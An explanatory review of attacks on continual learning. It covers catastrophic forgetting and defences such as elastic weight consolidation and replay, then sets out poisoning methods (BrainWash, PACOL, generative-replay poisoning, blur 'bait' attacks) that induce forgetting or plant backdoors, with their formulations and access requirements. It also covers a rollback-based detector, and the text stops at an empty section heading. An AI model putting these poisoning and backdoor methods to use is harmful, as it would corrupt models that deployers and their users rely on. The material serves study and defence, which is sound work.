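# Data poisoning, backdoors and selection attacks on continual learning

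## What is continual learning, and how can it be attacked?

Continual learning trains a machine learning model on a sequence of tasks or batches of data, with each update starting from the model the last one produced. The more usual practice is to gather all the data first and train once. A continual system might be a spam filter that learns from each week's new messages, or a medical classifier that learns to recognize a newly described cancer without starting over. The appeal is that it costs less than repeated retraining. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, companies often retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, on all their data, because updating it on new data alone works badly. This retraining is expensive, and becomes more so as models grow.

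Much of the research on continual learning, and on attacks against it, uses small image classifiers, but the idea has spread well beyond them. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes language models that are trained further on new text, then fine-tuned repeatedly, and that keep changing after release through memory stores outside the model.

Each update gives an attacker a chance to make the model fail, or misbehave when a trigger appears. The attacker can tamper with the training examples, the update process, or the selection of which examples the model trains on. How much damage each attack can do depends on what makes sequential training fragile even without an attacker.

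### Why networks forget

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training measures the network's error on some examples as a single number, the loss, and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it. This procedure does not account for earlier tasks, so when a network trained on task A is then trained on task B, lowering the loss on B moves the weights away from the values that suited A. Performance on A then collapses, often very quickly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

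In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small changes a network makes to learn a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. But van de Ven and colleagues recount that in experiments in 1989 and 1990, simple networks lost most of what they had learned after only a little training on different data. The same network can learn both tasks if the trainer mixes their examples together, so the forgetting comes from the order of the data rather than a lack of capacity. Someone who controls only which examples arrive, and when, therefore has considerable influence over what the network retains.

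A network whose weights hardly change will keep its old abilities but struggle to gain new ones. This trade-off between preventing forgetting and staying able to learn new things (plasticity) is known as the stability-plasticity dilemma.

### Ways to reduce forgetting

One family of methods penalises changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on. The standard example is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It replaces the ordinary loss with

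L(θ) = L_t(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where θ stands for all the weights together and θ_i for a single one. L_t(θ) is the loss on the new task t, which is all that ordinary training would minimise. θ*_i is the value that weight i had when training on the old task ended. F_i estimates how much weight i matters to the old task, and λ is a number the designer picks to set how heavily the old task counts against the new one.

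The F_i are the diagonal entries of a matrix called the Fisher information. Near the end of training, they measure how sharply the old task's loss curves upward as each weight moves away from its old value. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights each move by 0.1. If the old task depends heavily on one of them (F = 100) and barely on the other (F = 1), the penalties are 0.5 and 0.005. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring tying each weight to its old position, stiff for important weights and slack for the rest.

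They tested the method on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With plain training, the network became much worse at earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight preserved those tasks better but left the network too little freedom to learn new ones well. With the weighted penalty, the network learned new tasks while retaining the earlier ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting than with plain training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well. However, penalties of this kind often fail when the network must distinguish classes (categories of object) that never appeared together in training.

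Replay, also known as rehearsal, mixes old examples back into training. The system keeps a small store of past examples, the replay buffer, and a component called the replay sampler picks some of them for each training step. The total loss is the loss on the new examples plus the loss on the replayed ones. In the version that Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) studied in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, each step updates the weights once, using ten new examples and ten from the buffer.

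Replay works surprisingly well even with a small buffer. On a benchmark that splits 100 classes of small photographs into successive tasks, storing one example per class raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points over methods with no buffer, such as elastic weight consolidation, and storing thirteen raised it by about 28. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing systems on 900 million frames and found that a buffer of 5 million frames did only slightly worse than one of 450 million.

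Reservoir sampling is a common rule for choosing which examples to keep in a buffer that cannot hold them all. The first M examples fill the buffer, where M is its capacity. After that, the n-th example to arrive is stored with probability M/n, replacing a stored example chosen at random. Each of the n examples seen so far then has the same chance, M/n, of being in the buffer. With 500 places and 10,000 examples seen, that chance is 5%.

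Reservoir sampling gives every example an equal chance of being kept, but it can still leave the buffer unbalanced by chance. Chaudhry and colleagues found that when the buffer held fewer than about three examples per class, reservoir sampling often dropped some early classes entirely, and forgetting got worse. Rules that reserve equal space for every class did better; with one example per class, one such rule beat reservoir sampling by 3.5 points. Every example in those runs was genuine and correctly labelled, so an accidental imbalance was enough to do harm, though at a small scale.

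Some systems train a second model to generate data resembling the old tasks and replay that data, so they don't have to store the original examples. Good generators are hard to train, though, when the data are complex or keep changing. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, lists replay among the widely used methods for further training on new text. Hou and colleagues describe a recipe that mixes in a little of the original text and keeps losses on the old material close to negligible in models of up to 10 billion weights.

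The remaining approach leaves a large pre-trained model frozen and learns only small additions to it. In *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) keep a pool of prompts, which here are short strings of learned numbers, not written instructions. Each prompt has a key. The frozen model converts an incoming image into a list of numbers, and the system finds the keys closest to that list and attaches their prompts to the front of the input. Training adjusts the prompts and keys.

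If all tasks share a single prompt, forgetting returns. The survey *Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (2024) explains that each new task overwrites what the prompt held for the previous one. Using a pool of prompts instead, Wang and colleagues came close to the performance of replay methods without storing any past examples, and added only about 0.1% to the number of weights.

(There are also methods that give each task its own portion of the network. They figure little in the research on attacks.)

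### Settings and measures

How hard the problem is depends on what the system knows at test time. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) drew a distinction that most later work has adopted:

- In task-incremental learning, the system always knows which task an input belongs to, as when it must choose between "0" and "1" and knows that those are the only options.
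- In domain-incremental learning, the question stays the same while the conditions change, as with driving in different weather, and the system does not know which conditions apply.
- In class-incremental learning, the list of possible answers keeps growing and the system must choose among all of them: after a task on pianos and guitars and another on saxophones and violins, it has to tell all four apart.

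Class-incremental learning is usually the hardest of these, so a given drop in accuracy does not mean the same thing in every setting. This matters when comparing attacks, because some experiments reveal the task to the network and others don't.

Two measures recur throughout the field. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) set them out in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Write R_{i,j} for the accuracy on task j just after training on task i, and T for the number of tasks. Average accuracy is the mean over all tasks at the very end:

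ACC = (1/T) Σ_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}

Backward transfer is the average change on each earlier task between the moment the network learned it and the end of training:

BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{i=1}^{T−1} (R_{T,i} − R_{i,i})

The last task drops out, as nothing comes after it. Take three tasks with these accuracies, in per cent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after learning it | 90 | 88 | 85 |
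| At the end | 60 | 80 | 85 |
| Change | −30 | −8 | not counted |

Average accuracy is (60 + 80 + 85)/3 = 75%. Backward transfer is (−30 − 8)/2 = −19 percentage points, where a negative value means forgetting. Some papers on attacks flip the sign, so a larger number means more damage.

Either figure alone can be misleading. A network that has forgotten an old task (0%) and mastered a new one (100%) has the same average accuracy as a network that still scores 100% on the old task but has learned nothing of the new one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks of rotated digits, with five passes through each. Plain training ended with an average accuracy of 43% and a backward transfer of −40 points. Elastic weight consolidation reached 61% and −11. Their method, which keeps stored examples and adjusts any weight change that would raise the loss on them, reached 89% and −2, about as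 good as training on all the tasks shuffled together.

A team that tracks only forgetting, as measured by backward transfer, would miss an attack that keeps the network from learning a task. Suppose the network in the example above had failed to learn task 2 properly, scoring 50% on it both right after training on it and at the end. Average accuracy would fall from 75 to 65, but backward transfer would *improve*, from −19 to −15, because the network cannot lose an ability it never gained. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, which poisons one batch of data to block the learning of a later one.

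### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The terms for these attacks predate their use against continual learning. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. It also describes an attack on the detectors that guard industrial plants. These detectors often retrain on data from daily operation because the plant's normal readings drift, which is effectively continual learning, though it isn't called that. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later.

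*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard mathematical form of poisoning, which is one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner problem, the victim trains as usual on the altered data and ends up with weights θ(δ), where δ stands for the attacker's alterations. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the δ, within some size limit, that makes θ(δ) as harmful as possible. An exact solution is infeasible for deep networks because it would require tracing the effect of each alteration through an entire training run, so attackers approximate, usually by looking only one or a few training steps ahead.

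The harm can be general, such as low accuracy on all inputs, or very specific. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The trigger may be a small patch in the corner of an image, a particular word, or a physical object. One group of researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. The model works normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. But the attacker has to act twice, first to plant the backdoor and later to show the trigger to the finished model.

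The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to put the trigger on some training images and change their labels to the class the attacker wants. Anyone who looks at those images can see that the labels are wrong. A clean-label attack avoids this because every altered example keeps its correct label. It typically takes more poisoned examples, but it suits cases where somebody else does the labelling. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a shared database but antivirus tools assign the labels.

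Researchers score backdoors by attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If 950 of 1,000 triggered images get the chosen label, the rate is 95%. This rate means little without the accuracy on clean inputs, because a model that gave the chosen label to every image would score 100% but be too inaccurate to deploy.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) use "data poisoning" only for attacks that degrade a model overall, and treat backdoors separately. NIST's broader definition is more convenient, because an attacker can alter training examples either to degrade a model or to plant a backdoor. Attackers can also plant backdoors by tampering with the training code instead of the data.

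### Where an attacker can interfere

That last possibility is a reason to sort attacks by what the attacker changes, regardless of the aim. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) distinguishes attacks on inputs and on the update process from its own attack, which changes only which stored examples are replayed. If we extend this distinction to cover the order of training data, there are three places where an attacker can interfere.

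| What the attacker changes | Access needed | What stays unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| The examples (data poisoning) | The ability to add or alter examples in at least one batch. Some attacks also need a copy of the current model. | The training code, the loss calculation and the replay sampler. In a clean-label attack, the labels too. |
| The update process (update-pipeline attack) | The ability to change the training code, the loss calculation or the weights, or control of the training run for one task. | The stored dataset can stay exactly as it was. |
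| The selection of examples (selection attack) | Control over which genuine examples the system trains on, how often or in what order. In *Amnesia*, the attacker can also read the buffer's labels and logged losses. | Every input and label, the loss calculation, and the weights, except through ordinary training. |

These attacks require different kinds of access, as well as different amounts. If the system learns from public data, an attacker may be able to poison it without any access inside the organisation. Changing the update process or the sampler requires an insider, a break-in, or compromised third-party software. Guo and colleagues point to the third-party route, because developers freely reuse code and pre-trained weights from public repositories.

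The boundaries between these types of attack are not sharp. Malicious training code can add triggers to copies of the data during training, so the model learns from poisoned examples that are never stored on disk. A sampler is also code, so changing it could count as tampering with the update process. A selection attack is distinct because the model receives only genuine, correctly labelled examples, and an unmodified training procedure processes them. A content check, meaning any test that inspects the examples for altered inputs, wrong labels or triggers, therefore cannot detect it.

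Established lists of threats barely cover attackers who control which genuine examples the model sees. NIST names six capabilities an attacker might have, including control of training data, the model and source code, but not this kind of control. The closest is source code control, because NIST's examples include tampering with the random number generator, which Sharshar and colleagues mention as one way to take over a replay sampler.

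Some learning methods also rule out certain attacks. A system with no replay buffer, such as one that learns prompts for a frozen model, has no replay sampler for an attacker to control, so *Amnesia* does not apply to it directly. Poisoned examples are still a risk for any system that learns from data.

### What the sequence gives the attacker, and takes away

All of these attacks have counterparts against models that developers train only once. Learning in sequence adds several risks. The most obvious, which Kluss and Bunzel point out, is that every round of learning gives attackers another chance to slip in bad data. An attacker who misses one update can wait for the next, and one who knows what the model will learn later can prepare for it.

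Each update also starts from the weights that the last one left, so a corrupted update becomes the starting point for everything after it. Methods that restrain weight changes can make this worse. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) writes these methods as a single rule: at each task, find weights that fit the new data while staying close to the previous weights. If the previous weights are already corrupt, the rule holds the model near them, as elastic weight consolidation would. With replay, a poisoned example that gets into the buffer can be reused in many training steps, long after its batch has gone.

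Retraining from scratch would remove the effects of poisoning carried over in the weights, unless the poisoned examples are still in the dataset. But a continual learner often can't be retrained this way because it has discarded most of the old data. A malicious shift in the data is also somewhat harder to detect, because the data is expected to change from one task to the next.

However, later training can erase a backdoor, just as it can erase legitimate knowledge, because it changes the network's weights. Guo and colleagues planted three well-known backdoors while a network learned the first of five tasks. All three worked at first but had failed after two or three more tasks.

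How far the weights move depends on the method. In a small network learning pairs of digits, the same team's summary measure of weight change averaged 3.93 under elastic weight consolidation and 9.52 under a method based on stored examples. These figures do not directly show that a backdoor survives longer under one method than the other. They do suggest a trade-off for the defender, since a system built to preserve what it has learned cannot distinguish the parts an attacker put there.

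A selection attack aims to make the model forget, and it plants nothing that later training could erase. But it probably needs more sustained access, because the harm builds up only while the attacker chooses the examples. If the neglected examples are still in the buffer when the attack ends, normal replay could restore some of what the model lost.

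## How can poisoned examples make a model forget?

The simplest way to make a model forget an old task is to add some of the old examples to the new task's data with wrong labels. A network that has learned to tell 0s from 1s is then trained on 0s labelled "1" while it learns 4s and 5s, and little in the new data corrects the mistake. This works very well, but anyone who looks through the data will find digits that don't belong there. Most research has therefore gone into getting the same effect from examples that look normal and keep their correct labels.

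BrainWash, which Abbasi and colleagues released in 2023 and published in 2024, is the main example. It adds noise to the newest task's images, and the noise is chosen so that training on those images damages what the network learned from all the earlier tasks.

### How BrainWash works

The attacker has a copy of the victim's current network and the data for the task it will learn next, but doesn't have the data from earlier tasks or know which continual learning method the victim uses. Abbasi and colleagues give the example of a home robot that keeps learning about its surroundings. An attacker who tampers with the images of a new room could make the robot forget what it learned before.

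Without the old data, the attacker has no direct way to measure forgetting. BrainWash therefore uses model inversion to reconstruct approximate training images from the network. The attacker picks an old class and adjusts the pixels of an image until the network assigns it to that class. Many meaningless patterns would pass this test, so the procedure also penalises jagged images and favours those whose activations inside the network have averages and variances similar to the ones stored during its original training. This produces a set of stand-in images for each old task.

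The attacker then looks for the most harmful noise. The network has a shared body with weights θ, plus a separate output layer for each task t with weights ψ_t. Asterisks mark the weights that the network has before the attack. If T is the new task, the attacker solves

maximise over δ: Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} Σ_{j=1}^{M} L(x̂_{t,j}, ŷ_{t,j}; θ(δ), ψ*_t)

where θ(δ), ψ_T(δ) = argmin_{θ, ψ_T} Σ_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i + δ_i, y_i; θ, ψ_T)

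and every pixel of every δ_i stays between −ε and ε.

The second line describes the victim's training, which finds the weights that best fit the N new images x_i, each with its noise δ_i and its correct label y_i. The first line is the attacker's goal, which is to make the loss L on the M stand-in images x̂ for each old task as high as possible after this training. The limit ε keeps the noise from becoming too obvious.

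This version describes what Abbasi and colleagues call a reckless attacker, who doesn't care whether the victim learns the new task. A victim who checks accuracy on the new task would notice if it collapsed. The cautious attacker therefore subtracts a term from the quantity to be maximised:

η Σ_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i; θ(δ), ψ_T(δ))

This is the loss on the *clean* versions of the new images, and η sets how much the attacker cares about keeping it low.

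To approximate a solution, BrainWash simulates a single training step, checks what it did to the old tasks, adjusts the noise and repeats. A little algebra shows what this search is looking for. Write g_old for the gradient of the loss on the stand-in images and g_new(δ) for the gradient on the poisoned ones. One step of size α moves the weights by −α g_new(δ), so the loss on the old tasks changes by roughly

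−α g_old · g_new(δ)

Learning the new task also helps with the old ones if the two gradients point the same way, but harms performance on them if the gradients point in opposite directions. The attacker adjusts pixels to make the gradients oppose each other.

### How much the attack destroys

Abbasi and colleagues tested BrainWash on three collections of small photographs, which they split into 10 or 20 tasks. The victim models used elastic weight consolidation (EWC) or one of four related methods (MAS, RWALK, AFEC and ANCL) that also restrain changes to important weights. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, at the higher noise limit of ε = 0.3. Each cell shows backward transfer in percentage points, then accuracy on the new task in per cent.

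| New task's data | EWC | AFEC | ANCL | MAS | RWALK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −5.2 / 68.3 | −2.9 / 65.6 | −0.1 / 81.5 | −1.8 / 62.6 | −6.0 / 70.1 |
| Random noise | −12.2 / 57.5 | −14.4 / 52.4 | −3.6 / 68.5 | −9.6 / 67.5 | −25.5 / 48.8 |
| Cautious attacker | −24.7 / 42.2 | −24.2 / 49.0 | −6.2 / 53.8 | −22.8 / 50.7 | −32.5 / 47.0 |
| Reckless attacker | −29.1 / 25.5 | −24.6 / 36.9 | −30.4 / 44.3 | −17.9 / 45.0 | −21.6 / 53.5 |

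With EWC, the reckless attack raised average forgetting from about 5 points to 29. However, the random-noise row is a reason for caution, because noise at ε = 0.3 does harm even when it isn't optimised. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the attacker can shift each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white. With RWALK, random noise caused more forgetting than the reckless attack did.

The results at ε = 0.1 are better evidence that the optimisation matters. At that level, random noise usually made little difference to forgetting, and the reckless attack did more harm than random noise in all 15 combinations of method and dataset. On miniImageNet, a dataset of somewhat larger photographs, forgetting with EWC was 3.9 points on clean data, 1.5 with random noise and 23.1 under attack.

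The cautious attacker usually harmed the new task less than the reckless one did, but on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.3, accuracy on that task still fell by 12 to 28 points. A team with clean test data and a fair idea of what accuracy to expect would probably notice a drop that large.

Some of the damage also comes from bad training data in general. Abbasi and colleagues tested three older poisoning methods, none designed for continual learning, against EWC on CIFAR-100. The older methods caused 19 to 23 points of forgetting, compared with 29 for BrainWash. One of them cut accuracy on the new task to under 4%, which would be easy to notice.

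The attack worked about as well without the old data. It caused 28.8 points of forgetting with the stand-in images and 28.2 with the real old data. A cruder inversion, without the extra terms that make the images look natural, still caused 23.6 points. So deleting old data, which a company might do for privacy reasons, gives little protection once an attacker has the weights.

Replay didn't block the attack either, although the effect was smaller. With a buffer of 1,000 images and a network that wasn't told which task each image came from, ordinary replay had a backward transfer of −18.9 on clean data and −23.1 under attack. Backward transfer fell to −27.7 when the attacker could also read the buffer.

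### Why protecting important weights isn't enough

EWC is meant to stop new data from disturbing the weights that old tasks rely on. It fails here because it only penalizes changes to those weights, so enough pressure from the new data will still move them.

Take a single weight with importance F, and suppose the new data pulls on it with constant strength g. EWC's penalty pulls back with strength λFd, where d is how far the weight has moved from its old value. The two balance at

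d = g / (λF)

If F measures the old task's sensitivity correctly, the old loss has by then risen by about

½Fd² = g² / (2λ²F)

With λ = 1 and F = 100, a pull of 10 moves the weight by 0.1 and raises the old loss by 0.5. A pull of 20 moves it by 0.2 and raises the old loss by 2, so doubling the pull quadruples the damage. The attacker chooses data that pulls hard on the weights that matter.

The defender can respond by raising λ, but the penalty restrains learning from clean data as much as from poisoned data. Doubling λ halves how far either one moves the weights, so the network has trouble learning anything new. F is also only an estimate, accurate close to the old weights. Because it is computed for each weight separately, it can miss harm that comes from many weights moving together.

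Abbasi and colleagues tested this defence by training networks on nine tasks with various settings of λ, then poisoning the tenth. The attack increased forgetting at every setting, including the one that worked best on clean data. Higher values weakened the attack slightly but greatly reduced the network's general performance. The attacker did not know λ and had optimised the noise against training with no penalty.

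### Erasing one task and sparing the rest

BrainWash damages all the old tasks together. Earlier work targeted one task, hoping the others would look normal. In *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, Li and Ditzler (2022) started from the crude attack with mislabelled old examples and studied how to disguise it.

Those examples do their damage only through the gradient they contribute to each training step. Any other examples that produced the same gradient would move the weights in the same way. So the attacker takes images from the new task, leaves their labels alone, and searches for small changes to the pixels that satisfy

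∇_θ L(f(X_new + δ; θ), Y_new) ≈ ∇_θ L(f(X_old; θ), Y_flipped)

Here f is the network, X and Y are images and labels, and Y_flipped are wrong labels for the old images. Li and Ditzler measured the similarity of the gradients by the angle between them. The altered images come from the new task and are correctly labelled, but training on them changes the network in roughly the same way as training on the mislabelled old images would.

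This attacker needs the current weights, the new data and real data from the old task, which is more than the BrainWash attacker needs. Li and Ditzler found that the attack significantly reduced accuracy on the chosen task when they tested it against EWC and two similar methods.

Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, also attacked one task at a time and succeeded against EWC on variants of a handwritten-digit dataset. In an earlier version, *Training Time Adversarial Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, they pointed out that such an attack could go unnoticed because, if a learner keeps no old data, its owner can't test it on old tasks and so can't track whether it has forgotten one.

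Liu and Ditzler (2023) developed the gradient-matching idea further in *PACOL*. (The first author is Huayu Liu on its title page but Huayu Li on the 2022 paper, which *PACOL* calls "our previous work".) They alternated between adjusting the images and training the network on them, rather than matching gradients for one state of the network, so that the poison would keep working as the weights changed. They also tested attackers with less access, including some who had no copy of the victim's network and trained a substitute on similar data, in some cases without knowing the victim's design.

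The attacks always targeted the first of five tasks and poisoned the last two. When 5% of the images in those two tasks were poisoned, the first-task accuracy of a network using EWC on rotated digits fell from 63% to 56% if the attacker had full access to the network, or to 60% if the attacker used a substitute network of a different design. Systems that used generative replay (training a second model to produce imitations of old data) lost more accuracy on some benchmarks. When each task was a pair of digits, accuracy on the first pair fell from 87% to about 65%, with or without access to the victim's network.

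But the attack barely worked on photographs of animals and vehicles. With 3% of the images poisoned, accuracy stayed above 75%, compared with 78% on clean data. Disguising the poisoned examples also makes the attack much weaker. On the pairs of digits, openly mislabelled examples at a 5% poisoning rate cut accuracy on the first pair to 4%.

But the disguised images are harder to filter out. Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of a task and tested several filters that each discarded the 5% of images that looked most unusual. On digits, a filter that removes the images farthest from their class average caught 98% of the mislabelled images but only 8% of the *PACOL* ones, compared with the 5% that discarding images at random would have caught.

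The *PACOL* attack was hard to detect where it worked well, but on photographs it was both weaker and easier to find. A filter that looked for outliers in the network's internal representation of each photograph, rather than in the raw pixels, caught 58% of the poisoned ones.

### Poisoning generative replay

Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, found a way to make a system that uses generative replay produce wrong reminders of old tasks. Generative replay would otherwise seem to resist these attacks, because the system keeps producing correct reminders.

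The attack uses backdoor techniques to make a model forget. The attacker mislabels some of the current task's images and adds a faint trigger to each. A classifier trained on this data associates the wrong labels with the trigger, so its accuracy on clean images from the current task looks fine.

The harm comes later, through the generator. The attacker computes a different trigger for each image, based on the image's content, and the generator fails to reproduce most of these irregular patterns. But it does reproduce the wrong labels. When the system moves to its next task, it replays generated 0s labelled "1" without the triggers, and the classifier forgets how to tell 0s from 1s.

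Kang and colleagues tested this explanation. When 90% of a generator's training images carried one of these variable triggers, only about 40% of its output did. The generator reproduced a fixed white square in the corner almost perfectly. The attack therefore needs triggers that vary with the image. If the generator copied the trigger faithfully, the model trained on its output would learn a backdoor but still classify clean images correctly.

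On digits, the network's accuracy on each task reached nearly 100% while it learned that task, then fell to around 25% after it moved on to others. On small photographs, accuracy on past tasks dropped to 0%. Filtering the replayed images helped only a little.

A person checking labels would find the attack quickly, because a quarter of the images in the main experiments had a wrong label. Another 15% had a trigger with the right label, so that a trigger made for one image would not work on another. When each group made up only 5% of the images, accuracy on past digits stayed above 70%. But it fell to 35% in another run at the same levels, where the attacker practised on a classifier of a different design from the victim's. An attacker who knows less should not do better, so the results probably depend a good deal on the particular set-up.

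### An attacker who sees only one task

By 2024, most of these attacks assumed that the attacker had the victim's network, data from several tasks, or a good substitute for either. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) dropped these assumptions in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, which reached conference proceedings in 2026. They imagine a company that buys data from several suppliers and trains on one batch after another. A dishonest supplier sees only their own batch, has no access to the model, knows nothing about the other tasks, and can't tell when the company will use their data.

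Such an attacker can't optimise anything, so Pawlak and colleagues used standard image corruptions that anyone can download, mainly Gaussian blur. One version of the attack blurs every image in the task. The other, which they call the bait attack, blurs every image in half of the task's classes and leaves the rest sharp. The network can then use blur to tell the classes apart, which is easier than learning what the objects look like.

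They mainly attacked learning without forgetting (LwF), a method that stores no old examples. LwF penalises changes in the network's outputs rather than its weights, so that the updated network gives roughly the same old-class outputs on each new image as it did before the update. For comparison, they gave the same poisoned data to a network that trained on all the tasks at once. The table shows final accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes were split into five pairs. The attacker poisoned the third pair.

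| Training and attack | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF, clean | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| LwF, both classes blurred | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| LwF, one class blurred (bait) | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| All at once, clean | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| All at once, both classes blurred | 94.1 | 0.1 | 93.1 | 74.9 |
| All at once, one class blurred (bait) | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 | 83.8 |

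When the network learned all the tasks at once, the attack only affected accuracy on the poisoned task, because sharp images of the other eight classes were present throughout training. Under LwF, the bait attack lowered accuracy by 18.5 points on the earlier tasks and 13.7 points on the later ones, although none of those tasks contained altered images.

The earlier attacks aimed only at forgetting, whereas this work also shows harm to *later* tasks. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that a network which has learned to rely on a misleading cue, such as blur, finds it harder to learn real features afterwards. When they examined the network's outputs, they found that the bait attack had shifted the boundaries between classes slightly, without a general collapse, and that the error carried over into later tasks.

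Sequential training can be less fragile than training on everything at once. When both classes were blurred, overall accuracy fell by only 3 points under LwF but by 18 in the network that learned everything at once, because the damage spread further there.

Blurring the whole task did more harm on larger problems. With CIFAR-100, it cut LwF's overall accuracy from 48.8% to 39.1%, about the same as the bait attack. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 6.2 for the bait attack. Using five different corruptions in one task did less harm than using one, perhaps because the model no longer had a single simple cue to learn.

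The bait attack had a much smaller effect on EWC, lowering overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 18.2% to 14.8%. But guessing would score 10%, so the network had forgotten most of what it knew even without the attack, and its accuracy had little room to fall. Unlike the main BrainWash tests, this experiment also didn't identify the task for the network, so the two sets of EWC figures aren't comparable.

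Strengthening LwF's penalty tenfold increased the damage that poisoning did to earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1, but reduced the damage to later ones from 12.6 to 7.4. The increase may be partly because a network that remembers more can also forget more. LwF also uses the new images to check that old answers haven't changed, so if all those images are blurred, it may preserve the right answers only for blurred inputs.

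The attack has two limits. Blurring 80% of the images in the affected classes was much less effective than blurring 100%, so the attacker needs to control nearly all of them. This is possible for a supplier who provides the whole batch, but not for someone who contributes a few images to a shared pool. The second limit is that a clean replay buffer stops the damage from spreading to other tasks. With 2,000 stored examples, accuracy on earlier and later tasks hardly changed, though accuracy on the poisoned task still fell sharply. Pawlak and colleagues call this protection unrealistic, because their rules allow only one poisoned task and so guarantee that everything already in the buffer is clean.

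### Spotting the bad task and undoing it

Pawlak and colleagues explain why checking accuracy after each task may fail as a defence, even against plain blur. A company usually makes its validation set by holding back part of the new data, so if the supplier has blurred the data, the validation images are blurred too. The network scores well on them and badly on sharp images, which the company doesn't have. The company also doesn't know how hard the new task should be, so a mediocre score doesn't prove that the data was poisoned.

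They propose looking at how much the network changed instead:

1. Save the weights before training on the new task.
2. Train as usual, then run the task's images through both the old and the new version of the network.
3. At each layer, average the network's internal activity over all the images, and measure the distance between the two versions.
4. Add up these distances from layer to layer. The total climbs faster when the task is poisoned.
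5. If it climbs faster than it did on an early task known to be clean, restore the saved weights and skip the task.

With the best threshold tested, this caught 85% of the attacks that blurred a whole task and 70% of the bait attacks, with false alarms on about 2% of clean tasks. The bait attack is harder to catch because it leaves half of the data untouched.

The paper describes its test set as 92% clean, but the published rates instead match a set of about 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones. This matters for how the detector would perform in practice, where poisoning is presumably rare. If 80 tasks in 1,000 carried the bait attack, the detector would catch 56 and raise about 20 false alarms, so roughly a quarter of its rollbacks would discard good data.

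Even when the alarm is right, rolling back restores the network's earlier abilities but leaves the skipped task unlearned, so an attacker who only wanted to block that task has succeeded. The method also needs a trustworthy task near the start to set its threshold. Pawlak and colleagues tested it only on their own crude corruptions. The noise in BrainWash might change the network differently, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to keep the change small.

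### What each attacker needs

The attacks differ greatly in what they demand.

| Attack | Knowledge of the victim's model | Data the attacker sees | What the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Ditzler | Current weights | The new task and the targeted old task | Faint noise on part of the new task; labels correct |
| Han and colleagues | Access to the model | More than one task | Training data for a new task |
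| Liu and Ditzler | Current weights, or a substitute model | The new tasks, plus data from or resembling the old task | Faint noise on 1–5% of the new images; labels correct |
| Kang and colleagues | A substitute classifier and generator | Each task as it arrives | Triggers on up to 40% of images; up to 25% also get wrong labels |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Current weights | The new task only | Noise on up to all of the new images; labels correct |
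| Pawlak and colleagues | None | One task | Heavy corruption of half or all of the classes; labels correct |

In general, an attacker who knows less has to alter more. Liu and Ditzler could do some damage with a few per cent of a task because they had data from the task they wanted to erase. Pawlak and colleagues had nothing of the sort, and needed to ruin whole classes. (*Amnesia*, which manipulates replay, alters no examples at all but needs control of the sampler.)

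This trade-off makes filtering difficult. Most filters assume that poisoned examples are a small, unusual minority of the data. The examples Liu and Ditzler added fit that assumption, although their noise was often too faint for the filters to find. The assumption fails when every image in a task is blurred, because an image that stands out is then more likely to be a clean one.

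## Why do most backdoors fade, and what makes some last?

A backdoor has to last until someone shows the model its trigger, and in continual learning the model may have learned several more tasks by then. The first studies concluded that continual learners retain backdoors very well, but later studies found that most backdoors weaken as training continues. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the first studies tested each network before it had learned anything else.

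### The "false memory" studies

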